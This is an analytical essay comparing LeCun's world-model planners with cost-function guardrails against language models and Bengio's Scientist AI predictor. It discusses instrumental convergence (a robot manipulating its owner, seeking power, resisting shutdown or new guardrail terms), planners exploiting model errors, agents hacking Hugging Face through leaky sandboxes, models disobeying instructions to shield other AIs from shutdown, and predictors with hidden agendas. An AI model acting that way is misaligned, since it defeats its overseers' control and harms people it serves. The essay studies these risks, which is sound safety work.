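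Another of their theorems shows that a planner using the learned representation will find the same plan as one using the true variables, as long as rotating the representation leaves the planner's objective function unchanged. Rotation doesn't change the distance to a goal if the planner encodes the goal in the same way. But a limit on one variable, such as the temperature of a pan, can't be applied to the rotated representation until someone finds out which combination of numbers stands for temperature. Anyone who wants to write safety rules into such a planner would need to solve that problem.

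*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports the failures on a shared set of tests. In one of them, Push-T, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. On scenes like those in training, LeWM succeeded 94% of the time and DINO-WM 92%, compared with 75% for a method that imitates demonstrations. On a task with cubes, LeWM scored 72% and DINO-WM 86%, compared with 84% for imitation.

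The researchers then altered the scenes. In this evaluation, LeWM solved 50.8% of the unaltered scenes, but 22% when the block changed colour, 12% when the agent did, and 6% when the background did. None of these changes affects how the block moves. DINO-WM's success rate fell less, but it was only 20% on unaltered scenes and 10% with a new background.

More accurate prediction may not improve planning. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) tracked JEPA world models through training on Push-T. Prediction error kept falling, but planning success levelled off after the first pass through the data, and over the next 15 checkpoints the two were almost uncorrelated. Failures clustered in situations that the training data rarely covered. Maes and colleagues likewise found that successful and failed plans had similar prediction errors.

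Search can make the effects of a model's errors worse, because a planner picks the actions with the best predicted results, and these may be the ones about which the model is most wrong. Maes and colleagues suspect that this happened to TD-MPC2, another planner they tested, which succeeded only 12% of the time on Push-T when it had to learn from recordings. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved an upper bound, based on a JEPA's training error, on how far its plans fall short of the best ones. The bound doesn't imply that every fall in training error improves the plans.

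### LeCun's case against language models

At a July 2026 conference in Paris, which Dina reported on, LeCun said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He also argues that the world is too unpredictable for a model that tries to predict every detail, which is why a JEPA predicts representations. In Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), he concludes that language models cannot truly reason or plan and "can't predict the consequences of their actions". He calls the belief that scaling them up will produce human-level intelligence "simply false".

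In Seoul in October, LeCun said there are still no robots that can do a task without training and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere, even though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. He accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he attributed to the predictable sequences in those subjects. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these remarks in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), citing The Korea Herald. LeCun also claims that planners of his kind would be safer, but none of these arguments is relevant to that claim.

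World models also learn less efficiently than children. A four-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has seen about 17,500 hours of the world. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video, over fifty times as much, and still could not reliably grasp a box.

LeCun also concedes more about mathematics than he appears to. Language models have now solved problems that had been open for decades, which they could not have done by continuing familiar sequences. This refutes the broad claim that they cannot reason or plan. The narrower claim, that they cannot cope with the physical world, could still be true, because mathematics has exact rules and proofs that can be checked, while the physical world does not. That claim has to be tested with evidence from robots.

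### Language models take control of robots

In June 2026, the roboticist Martial Hebert pointed out that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug (ABC News, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, 2026). By September, an OpenAI employee had connected the company's new GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. After five rounds, it produced a good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge (Williams, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026).

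Systematic tests followed in November. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports on models that controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, doing a sum on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor.

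The failures fit LeCun's argument better. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. Simulation also leaves out much of what makes real robots difficult.

Results on real robots are lower but rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, running each task 30 times. The average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The new model was the first AI system in this test to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Cloth and other soft objects are a standard example of things whose physical behavior is hard to predict.

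Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares language models with specialised systems more directly. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines many benchmarks into one index. In late November, language models held the top two places, ahead of every model designed specifically to control robots. Dedicated robot models had also improved, but at the slower pace of the previous two years. The language models were slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, the best of them fully completed one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115.

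GPT-6.2 Astra does far better with robots than its programming scores would predict, so Playground believes that the leading companies have started training their models specifically for robots. If so, skill with language did not simply carry over to the physical world. This makes little difference to a funder, because companies could still extend the mainstream design to a new field by training it there. LeCun may still be right that a model trained only on text would fail, but a world model has to beat systems like GPT-6.2 Astra, which also works from camera images and writes code to move the robot.

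### Where world models lead, and what a rival would need

World models have their clearest lead in learning from video. When Assran and colleagues published V-JEPA 2, it was the best system at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. Its top five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system, which used a language model with 8 billion weights. Planning by predicting representations also takes much less computation than planning by generating video. Dreamer 4, which learned from recorded Minecraft play, outperformed the methods that only imitated the recordings.

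A JEPA can also learn some things from far less data. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a small JEPA on text and compared how it and image-recognition networks organise their representations. The JEPA matched those networks more closely than any language model they tested, including models more than 600 times its size. It needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction to reach the same match. This is an impressive gain in efficiency, but having representations similar to an image network's is not enough alone for a model to write programs or answer questions.

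World models do not lead in programming, mathematics, research or office work, which are what companies buy frontier models for. They no longer clearly lead in controlling robots either. The published percentages for V-JEPA 2 and GPT-6.2 Astra come from different robots and tasks, so they don't show which would perform better on the same test. However, Playground's index gives little reason to expect a specialised design to perform better.

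To become a general-purpose rival, a world model would have to accept goals in words, because no one can supply an image of a legal argument or a program that hasn't been written yet. It would have to break long tasks into stages itself, which people did for V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4. It would need a memory that lasts for days rather than seconds. Its predictions would have to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, where current models do worst. It would also need a way to represent a codebase or a negotiation as a state that changes when someone acts, which it won't learn from video alone.

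A developer could supply several of these by attaching a world model to a language model. Assran and colleagues did something similar by connecting V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined model set new records for its size at answering questions about video. That makes world models more plausible as components of mainstream systems than as replacements for them. A world model that only checks another system's actions could also leave the goals and long plans to that system. It would still have to predict the results of unusual actions correctly, which a model that fails when the background changes colour is not ready to do.

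### The money behind the approach

Investors have put large sums into world models despite these gaps. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, announced a first funding round of $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Tech Times describes it as reportedly the largest first round for any European start-up. In early June the company had about a dozen staff, no product, and multi-year research plans. Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-AI company Nabla, is chief executive, and LeCun is executive chairman.

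Techstrong lists Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Meta, Runway and the self-driving companies Waymo and Wayve among the companies building world models. It also reports that two others, AMI Labs and World Labs, raised a combined $2.64 billion in new capital between February and August 2026. That is small compared with the trillions of dollars that ABC News reports investors are committing to leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is far more than a safety donor could offer. It also funds the same general improvements in prediction and planning that a grant for the performance bet would.

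## Planning under built-in safety objectives: LeCun's case and its critics

LeCun's approach to safety is to have a planner pick the actions whose predicted results have the lowest cost, and to have engineers write safety terms into that cost. A plan that the world model predicts will end in injury would then have a high cost, however well it served the task.

### The cost function

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out an agent with six modules. Perception estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes actions, and a world model predicts what they will lead to. A cost module gives each predicted state a number that stands for discomfort. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand. The cost of a state s is

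C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which engineers write and training cannot change. LeCun's suggested terms for a robot include costs for excessive force, dangerous heat and low battery charge. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a cost for violating hard-coded behavioural constraints. The TC terms form the critic, a trained network that estimates future intrinsic costs. The weights u and v set how much each term counts.

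In slides for a later talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) separates the objective for the task from guardrail objectives, which stay fixed. If K is the task cost, each Gᵢ is a guardrail cost and V is the critic, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

J = Σₜ [ K(sₜ) + Σᵢ uᵢ Gᵢ(sₜ) + V(sₜ) ], with sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ),

where Pred is the world model. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again, as V-JEPA 2's robot planner does. That planner has only a task cost, the distance to a picture of the goal, with no guardrails and no critic.

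A language model has no such step. Developers can train it to make good behaviour more likely, and it may reason about consequences before it answers, but nothing forces the answer to follow from the reasoning. LeCun (2024) calls language models "doomed" in slides for a talk at Harvard and presents planning under objectives as the steerable and safe alternative. He said in a Paris talk, covered in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that systems that plan this way would be safe by design and would not depend on fine-tuning.

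LeCun reasonably points out in his 2022 paper that an objective is easier to write than a complete set of behaviours, and that a planner can adapt when conditions change. A robot that learns from demonstrations to carry cups carefully past people may not take the same care with a ladder, whereas a penalty on predicted injury applies to both. An engineer can also read the penalty, raise its weight and rerun the same situation to see what changes, without retraining anything.

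### A robot with a penalty for harm

Suppose a household robot has to bring someone hot tea while a child plays on the floor. The task cost is the number of minutes the delivery takes, and never delivering the tea counts as 30. The guardrail cost is the predicted probability of injuring someone, multiplied by a weight u. The short route passes beside the child, takes one minute and carries a 1% risk. The route behind the sofa takes two minutes and carries a 0.01% risk. Leaving the critic aside, the totals are:

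| Weight u | Short route | Long route | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.005 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 2.1 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,001 | 102 | 30 |

The robot brushes past the child at the lowest safety weight, goes around her at the middle one, and stays still at the highest. Someone has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid a given risk of injury. LeCun's design at least makes that decision explicit, so other people can find it and object to it.

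Now suppose the child crawls under a blanket and the robot's perception loses track of her. The predicted risk on the short route falls to 0.01%. At a weight of 1,000, that route's total is now 1.1, less than the 2.1 for going round, so the robot walks over the blanket. The formula was correct, but it applied the penalty to a wrong estimate of the risk.

Estimates like this one are hard to get right because the guardrail has to work from the world model's representation. In a system like V-JEPA 2, the numbers in that representation have no labels, so somebody would have to train another network to read "child" and "scalded" from them. Klindt and colleagues' proof does little to help, since it allows the representation to mix the true variables together. Small changes can also cause such systems to fail. LeWM had failures after a change of background colour, and homes vary much more than that.

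Sensors solve only part of the problem. A robot can measure the current force on its gripper, but planning also requires predicting the force several seconds ahead, which only the world model can do.

The critic has a different weakness. If the robot leaves a towel on a hot stove, a fire may start twenty minutes later, long after the planned actions end. Only the critic can count that fire against the plan. In the simplest version LeCun describes, the critic learns by reducing

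‖IC(s_τ₊δ) − TC(s_τ)‖²,

where s_τ is a stored state and IC(s_τ₊δ) is the intrinsic cost a time δ later. A robot that has never started a fire has no record of one, so its critic will probably rate the towel as harmless. The memory can also store episodes that the world model imagined, but a model that does not foresee fires will not imagine them. Developers could stage accidents in a simulator, provided they think of the right ones.

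### Why more search can make matters worse

A planner's search favours plans whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose a planner compares 800 plans, as many as V-JEPA 2's planner tried in each round, each with a true cost of 10. If the model's estimates are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate will be about 6.8. With only ten plans, it would be about 8.5, so the larger search makes the estimate more misleading without finding a better plan.

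If half of the 800 plans involve unfamiliar situations, where the standard deviation is 3, the planner will almost certainly choose one of those, with an estimated cost of about 1. It therefore favors the situations where its model is least accurate, although nobody designed it to seek novelty.

Gradient-based search, one of the methods LeCun suggests, can find such errors more efficiently. The planner calculates how a small change in each action would alter the predicted cost, then shifts the actions to lower it. Researchers use much the same method to build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to make a neural network's output badly wrong.

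*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) traces the limited success of gradient planning to a mismatch of this kind. Developers train a world model to predict but then use it to optimise, and the optimiser exploits the model's poor predictions. The paper proposes training the model further on adversarial cases, which makes the predicted cost vary more smoothly as the actions change. Maes and colleagues suspected that a similar fault caused TD-MPC2's poor results at pushing a block into place.

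These experiments measured failed tasks, not injuries, so they do not show how often a guardrail would fail to stop a harmful plan. There is reason to expect guardrails to do worse than task costs, because developers can collect thousands of examples of a block in the right place, but serious accidents are rare and developers do not want to cause more of them to get data.

### Decisions the guardrails do not reach

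LeCun's paper also leaves two gaps unrelated to prediction. Planning is slow, so he gives the agent a faster mode in which a trained policy maps the perceived state directly to an action. The agent first solves a task by planning, then trains the policy to reproduce the result. In the faster mode, neither the world model nor the cost module affects the choice. A robot that has carried tea a thousand times might therefore carry it the next time without evaluating the penalty for harm. The policy should have learned to act safely from the earlier plans, but developers of language models likewise hope that training has taught their models to act safely.

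The second gap is that the weights on the intrinsic cost can change. LeCun insists that the cost itself must be immutable, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, but he also lets the configurator set the weight on each intrinsic term so that the agent can focus on different goals at different times. A guardrail whose weight is close to zero has little effect, even if its code never changes. Engineers could fix both gaps by locking the weights and checking every reactive choice against the guardrails, though the checks would make those choices slower.

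### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full time on how to give brain-like AI good motives, wrote the fullest reply to LeCun, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts that the design might lead to controllable AI, but argues that it will do so only if someone works out what code to put in the intrinsic cost, and that nobody knows how. LeCun's paper covers that question in a few sentences.

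Byrnes first considers the drives LeCun mentions for hunger, pain and curiosity. If a robot is driven to avoid a low battery and predicts that its owner might not recharge it, it has a reason to sweet-talk the owner or find a way to recharge without permission. A robot that avoids pain has a reason to gain power over anyone who might hurt it. A curious robot has a reason to escape people who give it nothing new to do. This pattern is called instrumental convergence. Power, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may all seek them.

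He thinks deleting the three drives would not be enough. Curiosity may be necessary for the system to learn, and a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell creates the same pressure. He also does not think developers can rely on treating the AI well, as a good employer would. People respond to kindness because they have other motives too, such as friendship and respect for norms, whereas a sociopath may return a kindness only as long as doing so benefits them.

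LeCun gives no method for building the drives that are supposed to make the system kind, such as enjoying human company and praise and disliking human pain, so Byrnes supplies one. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether anyone nearby is joyful and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost. An AI that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin might get the highest score, because its victims would be cheerful, grateful and free of pain. Byrnes sees no strong reason to believe that the AI wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it certainly would.

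The scheme needs the scoring network to rate scenes, and the critic to rate plans, unlike any in their training. The AI's own search will look for inputs that either network mistakenly rates as good. Byrnes imagines an AI that likes watching films of happy people, edits them, and discovers a strange texture that greatly raises the score. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching off the film. Even if the kind drives worked, the system would add them to the selfish ones, which could still outweigh them.

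An obvious defence is to penalise unfamiliar plans. Byrnes thinks this may have some merit, but expects simple versions to cripple the AI's ability to learn and invent. That would matter little for a robot that carries tea, but a system meant to rival frontier models at research would lose most of the abilities the performance bet depends on.

Finally, he objects to treating an AI's attitude to humans as a detail for later. If someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species this way, he says, the sensible response would be to stop everything else until that was settled. Researchers who perfect the world model first could end up with a recipe for capable AI that does not care about people. A donor who pays for better world models and hopes that someone else will write the guardrails is taking this risk.

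The rating scheme is the weakest part of the critique, and Byrnes admits it is a guess at what LeCun had in mind. One reader objected that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's representation as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease one of the two problems but would make labelling harder, because people would have to label numbers they cannot interpret. He also asked how a fixed cost could keep working when the representation changes as the system learns.

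*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes by proposing changes to the architecture. In the discussion under his post, a commenter suggested translating the representation into text and keeping the upper levels of the world model nearly unchanged for five years at a time so that people could keep up. That might well be safer, but frontier developers now replace their models every few months, and few would agree to it. In December 2025 Byrnes was still calling for a research field devoted to designing reward functions, which suggests he thought the problem was still unsolved.

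### LeCun's answers

LeCun does not appear to have replied to Byrnes directly, but he had already addressed instrumental convergence in a 2019 exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself, since it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers.

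The first was that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. This works for a single errand with a clear end, but not for a robot with ongoing duties or for the agent in LeCun's later paper, whose ultimate goal is to keep its intrinsic cost low over the long run.

His second answer was that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. Byrnes doubts that engineers know how to write safeguards that work, even if they remember to include them.

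LeCun's third answer was that engineers could add new terms when they saw bad behaviour they had not foreseen, much as people use education and laws. This is the most practical of his five answers, and it is how engineers improve most machines, but it works only if the machine accepts the change. Suppose the tea robot predicts that a new term will stop it from finishing its work. Letting the engineer near the controls would then score badly under its current cost function. The 2022 paper makes this harder by requiring that the intrinsic cost not be open to external modification. Taken literally, that requirement would stop engineers as well as vandals from changing it.

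His last two answers concerned what people could do about a machine that had already turned hostile. He argued that physics limits even a superintelligent machine and leaves it open to physical attack, and that people could build a second machine that specialises in neutralising the first. Neither answer makes the first machine's objective safer, and both assume that people notice the danger in time.

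LeCun has since relied more on human judgment than on any particular mechanism. Readers discussing *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* quote 2023 posts in which he says that AI systems would want to take over only if someone designed them to, and that the worst outcome is that people fail to make them safe and so do not deploy them. One reader noted that the second claim depends on how much warning developers get and whether companies would really stop.

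LeCun spoke to Fortune in October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies the phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the interview it refers to a recent run of incidents with rogue agents. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, also takes the phrase to refer to those incidents. In one of them, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. LeCun said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments that were supposed to contain the agents.

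LeCun may be right about the sandboxes, but his remark counts against his proposal. If agents can do exactly what people asked and still break into another company, the request left something out. A planner that minimises a written cost function would also do exactly what people asked, and could fail in the same way. The incident also weakens his claim that the worst outcome is a decision not to deploy, since by his account these agents did their damage when they should have been confined.

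Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, takes the opposite view to LeCun's on the danger. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his warning that an AI pursuing an ordinary goal could derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people. This is the instrumental convergence argument, which applies to a planner at least as clearly as to a language model.

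LeCun was just as relaxed in Seoul eleven days after the Fortune interview appeared. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He expects gradual progress, which would give engineers time to correct mistakes. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. If fine-tuning works well enough for that, his own design has a smaller safety advantage than his talks suggest.

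In the Fortune interview, LeCun called effective altruism, the movement behind much of the philanthropic money for AI safety, "super toxic" and said that many people in the field have an agenda to push. He is the best-known advocate of this architecture and does not seem to regard Byrnes's problem as urgent, so donations for world models in general are unlikely to fund work on it.

### How much of the safety bet survives

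The design still has one advantage, which Byrnes himself acknowledges. Its world model and critic are separate, and engineers know where each is stored, what it does and how training changes it. They can test the critic on its own, replace a guardrail without changing the rest of the system, and record which term determined each action. A reviewer can also read the list of terms, which a language model doesn't have, and point out that none covers fire before the robot enters a house.

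But most of the system remains opaque. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a deep neural network trained by gradient descent. The guardrails get all their information about the world from those networks. A reviewer can therefore approve every line of the penalty for injury without knowing whether the robot will detect a child under a blanket.

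The bet is therefore strongest for a machine with a narrow job in familiar surroundings, such as a warehouse robot could have, where engineers can measure the harms that matter and limit how widely the planner searches. An AI that does original research or runs a business doesn't fit that description, because it is valuable for finding plans that nobody has tried, and its guardrails are least reliable on those plans. For such a system, LeCun's design moves the alignment problem from training a policy to writing and measuring a cost function, without clearly making it easier.

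An experiment could test whether this judgment is too harsh. Researchers could give a planner a guardrail, let it search through ten plans, then a thousand, then a million, and measure how often the plan it rates as safe causes harm in an accurate simulator. If the rate of harm stayed flat as the search grew, LeCun would have evidence that his guardrails keep working when a planner considers more plans. If the rate rose, a more capable planner would be more dangerous, even when its cost function rated its plans as safe.

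## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

LeCun's planner pursues goals that engineers write, whereas Yoshua Bengio wants the learned part of an AI system to have no goals. His proposal, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, including a statement about what an action would cause, without favoring any outcome. LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as resting on intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world, and proposes pursuing the first while limiting the other two.

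### Averaging over theories

The 2025 paper that introduced Scientist AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, gives it two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. If D is the data and T is a theory, Bayes' rule gives the theory's probability as

P(T | D) = P(D | T) P(T) / P(D).

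Here P(T) is the prior, the theory's probability before any data, which is higher for simpler theories. P(D | T) measures how well the theory predicts the data. The probability that an action a leads to a harm H is then

P(H | a, D) = Σ_T P(T | D) P(H | a, T).

Suppose an AI agent runs a city's water supply and proposes a cheaper disinfectant. According to one theory, the disinfectant is harmless in every kind of pipe. According to another, it dissolves lead from old pipes. Every trial so far used new plastic pipes, so both theories fit the data equally well. The first is simpler and has a probability of 90%, which leaves 10% for the second. If the chance of poisoning people is 0.1% under the first theory and 60% under the second, the average is

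0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 6.1%.

If the city accepts a risk of at most 1%, the system blocks the change. A system that relied only on its best theory would have put the risk at 0.1% and approved it.

Engineers then try the disinfectant in an old lead pipe and find no lead in the water. If the first theory gave that result a probability of 95% and the second 5%, the second theory's probability falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The estimated risk falls to about 0.45%, and the change can go ahead. The system starts out cautious and becomes less cautious as evidence comes in, but only if the lead theory is among those it considers. Without that theory, it would have put the risk at just 0.1% from the start.

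Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because there are too many possible theories. LawZero plans to approximate it with a trained neural network and leave a margin for error. If the network's estimates are within 0.3 percentage points of the exact answer, a system with a 1% limit should block anything the network estimates at above 0.7%. Choosing the margin requires knowing the size of the error, and LawZero has left measuring it to future work. The expected accuracy also applies to typical questions, so the network could still be overconfident about rare ones, and an agent looking for a way past the limit would have a reason to find those.

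### Separating what people say from what is true

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio asks whether AI should still imitate humans as it approaches human ability. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he cited experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. Rewards in training don't readily explain this, but imitation of humans might, since people protect others like themselves.

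*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network could learn to explain human writing without imitating it. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true. Before training, software would record measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as communication acts, which state who said something, where and when. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat would therefore enter the data only as the fact that somebody published the claim.

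A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might explain why people said what they said, and the Predictor assigns each one a probability. Whenever someone claims that X is true, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals. For the flat-Earth page, a better explanation is that its writers belong to a group with false beliefs, because a flat Earth would conflict with most of the other data. To answer a harder question, the system can sample several sets of hidden statements and average the results, much as the 2025 design averages over theories.

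LawZero hopes that people could then ask about the world, using the form for facts, and get an answer rather than a prediction of what a person would say. But most of the verified facts would come from mathematics, software and science, whereas many safety questions concern people. For example, no training record contains the verified answer to whether an email will mislead its reader. On such questions, the network might learn to treat "true" as "what informed people would say".

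Bengio and colleagues reply that real facts explain many records at once, so a network that has to account for all its data efficiently will tend to rely on them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if this failed in some field, the Predictor would give probabilities far from 0 and 1. But it could also be confidently wrong if nearly all its sources shared the same mistake. The July paper treats the network's reliance on real facts as an assumption to test. It suggests putting the same question in both forms, paraphrasing and translating it, and checking whether the answers contradict one another. Researchers could start with small models.

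Even a network that passed them might hold beliefs it cannot put into words. AI safety researchers call the problem of uncovering a model's real beliefs "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The July paper makes the more guarded claim that its design only partly solves the problem.

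### Comparing an action with doing nothing

The same Predictor would also serve as a guardrail. Given a proposed action, it would estimate the probability of a harm H twice, once assuming that the action goes ahead and once assuming that it does not. People would choose the harms and describe them in ordinary language, whereas guaranteed safe AI needs a formal definition. The guardrail works with odds, p / (1 − p), and blocks the action if

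log odds(H | action) − log odds(H | no action) ≥ α,

where α is a limit that people set.

The rule also applies to the Predictor's answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system returns no prediction.

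In the water example, suppose the risk of poisoning is 0.1% if the city keeps its old disinfectant. The new one raises the odds about 65-fold before the test on the lead pipe and about 4.5-fold after it. A tenfold limit would block the change before the test and allow it after, as the 1% limit did.

A limit on relative odds can miss large increases in probability when the risk is already high. An action that raises the chance of a disaster from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds by only 2.3 and would pass a tenfold limit, so developers would also need to limit the added probability. The rule also treats inaction as safe, but stopping may be dangerous for an agent that has shut one valve at a chemical plant and is about to open another. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis.

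### What the safety case proves

The July paper mainly addresses the risk that a Predictor could have a hidden agenda and give slightly wrong answers to steer the people who rely on it. LawZero's main defence is a training rule called consequence-invariance, under which nothing in training may reward or select a Predictor for what its answers would cause. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of past data, and engineers may not choose between two saved versions by checking which made better forecasts after release.

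This strictness matters because a system rewarded in training for accurate forecasts could improve its score by making the world easier to predict. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

Removing the reward removes the incentive, but training involves chance and could still produce a harmful Predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem addresses this possibility. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of a chosen harm, compared with giving no answers at all, by more than a set limit. The paper then groups all possible Predictors into bands according to their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the most by which training can multiply the share in a band. At every stage of training,

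P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that a finite C exists. How low the bound is depends on C and R, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Their example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 dangerous replies to each. The Predictor checking the chatbot would have to wrongly let all 10,000 replies through. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

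They call the calculation illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But neural networks' errors are often far from independent. A Predictor that had learned to treat growing emotional dependence as harmless could approve all 10,000 replies because of that single mistake. The appendix allows for a similar possibility, that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors are of a kind that networks make easily.

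The chatbot example also shows that a Predictor can be dangerous without any agenda. An untrained network may give about the same probability of harm whether or not a reply goes out. The predicted increase is then close to zero, so the guardrail lets every reply through. This is a serious problem if another system is writing the replies, but not if the Predictor only answers questions, because its answers would be useless. The paper excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, but anyone using the Predictor as a checker would have to test its accuracy to rule them out.

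The case for a small C is stronger. Since training contains no signal about consequences, it could favour dangerous Predictors only by coincidence. Researchers could look for such coincidences by testing whether the quantities that guide training also predict which of several equally accurate networks are dangerous. They could also search for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but a failed search would not prove it.

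The paper also offers a simpler argument for readers who doubt these claims. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the exact Bayesian answer, and a guardrail that used the exact answer would be safe. The second step is an assumption, and it could fail because many small risks can compound. If each of 1,000 released answers raised the odds of a harm by 1%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold, taking the probability of the harm from one in a million to about 2%.

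The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, hostile queries, interactions between several Predictors, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, so a hazard that the data do not reveal would not count. So far, LawZero has only an argument that hidden agendas are unlikely under certain conditions, and nobody has yet shown that a real system meets those conditions.

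### The evidence so far

LawZero appears to have published no results from a trained Scientist AI. The July paper is purely theoretical and doesn't include a finished method for sorting the data. None of the three papers on LawZero's research page describes a trained version. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described researchers as still building the system.

One of the three papers does report an experiment, on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed the models' internal signals during one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances, dropout, in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This result adds to the worry that models behave differently under observation, but it is not evidence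 that Scientist AI would behave better.

Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models from scratch, each with fewer than about 10 billion weights, and compare them with ordinary open models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would take a larger existing model and train it further with the new objective and the sorted data. The second would produce a more capable system sooner, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to training from scratch. In both, LawZero would measure whether the models deceive less and remain as capable.

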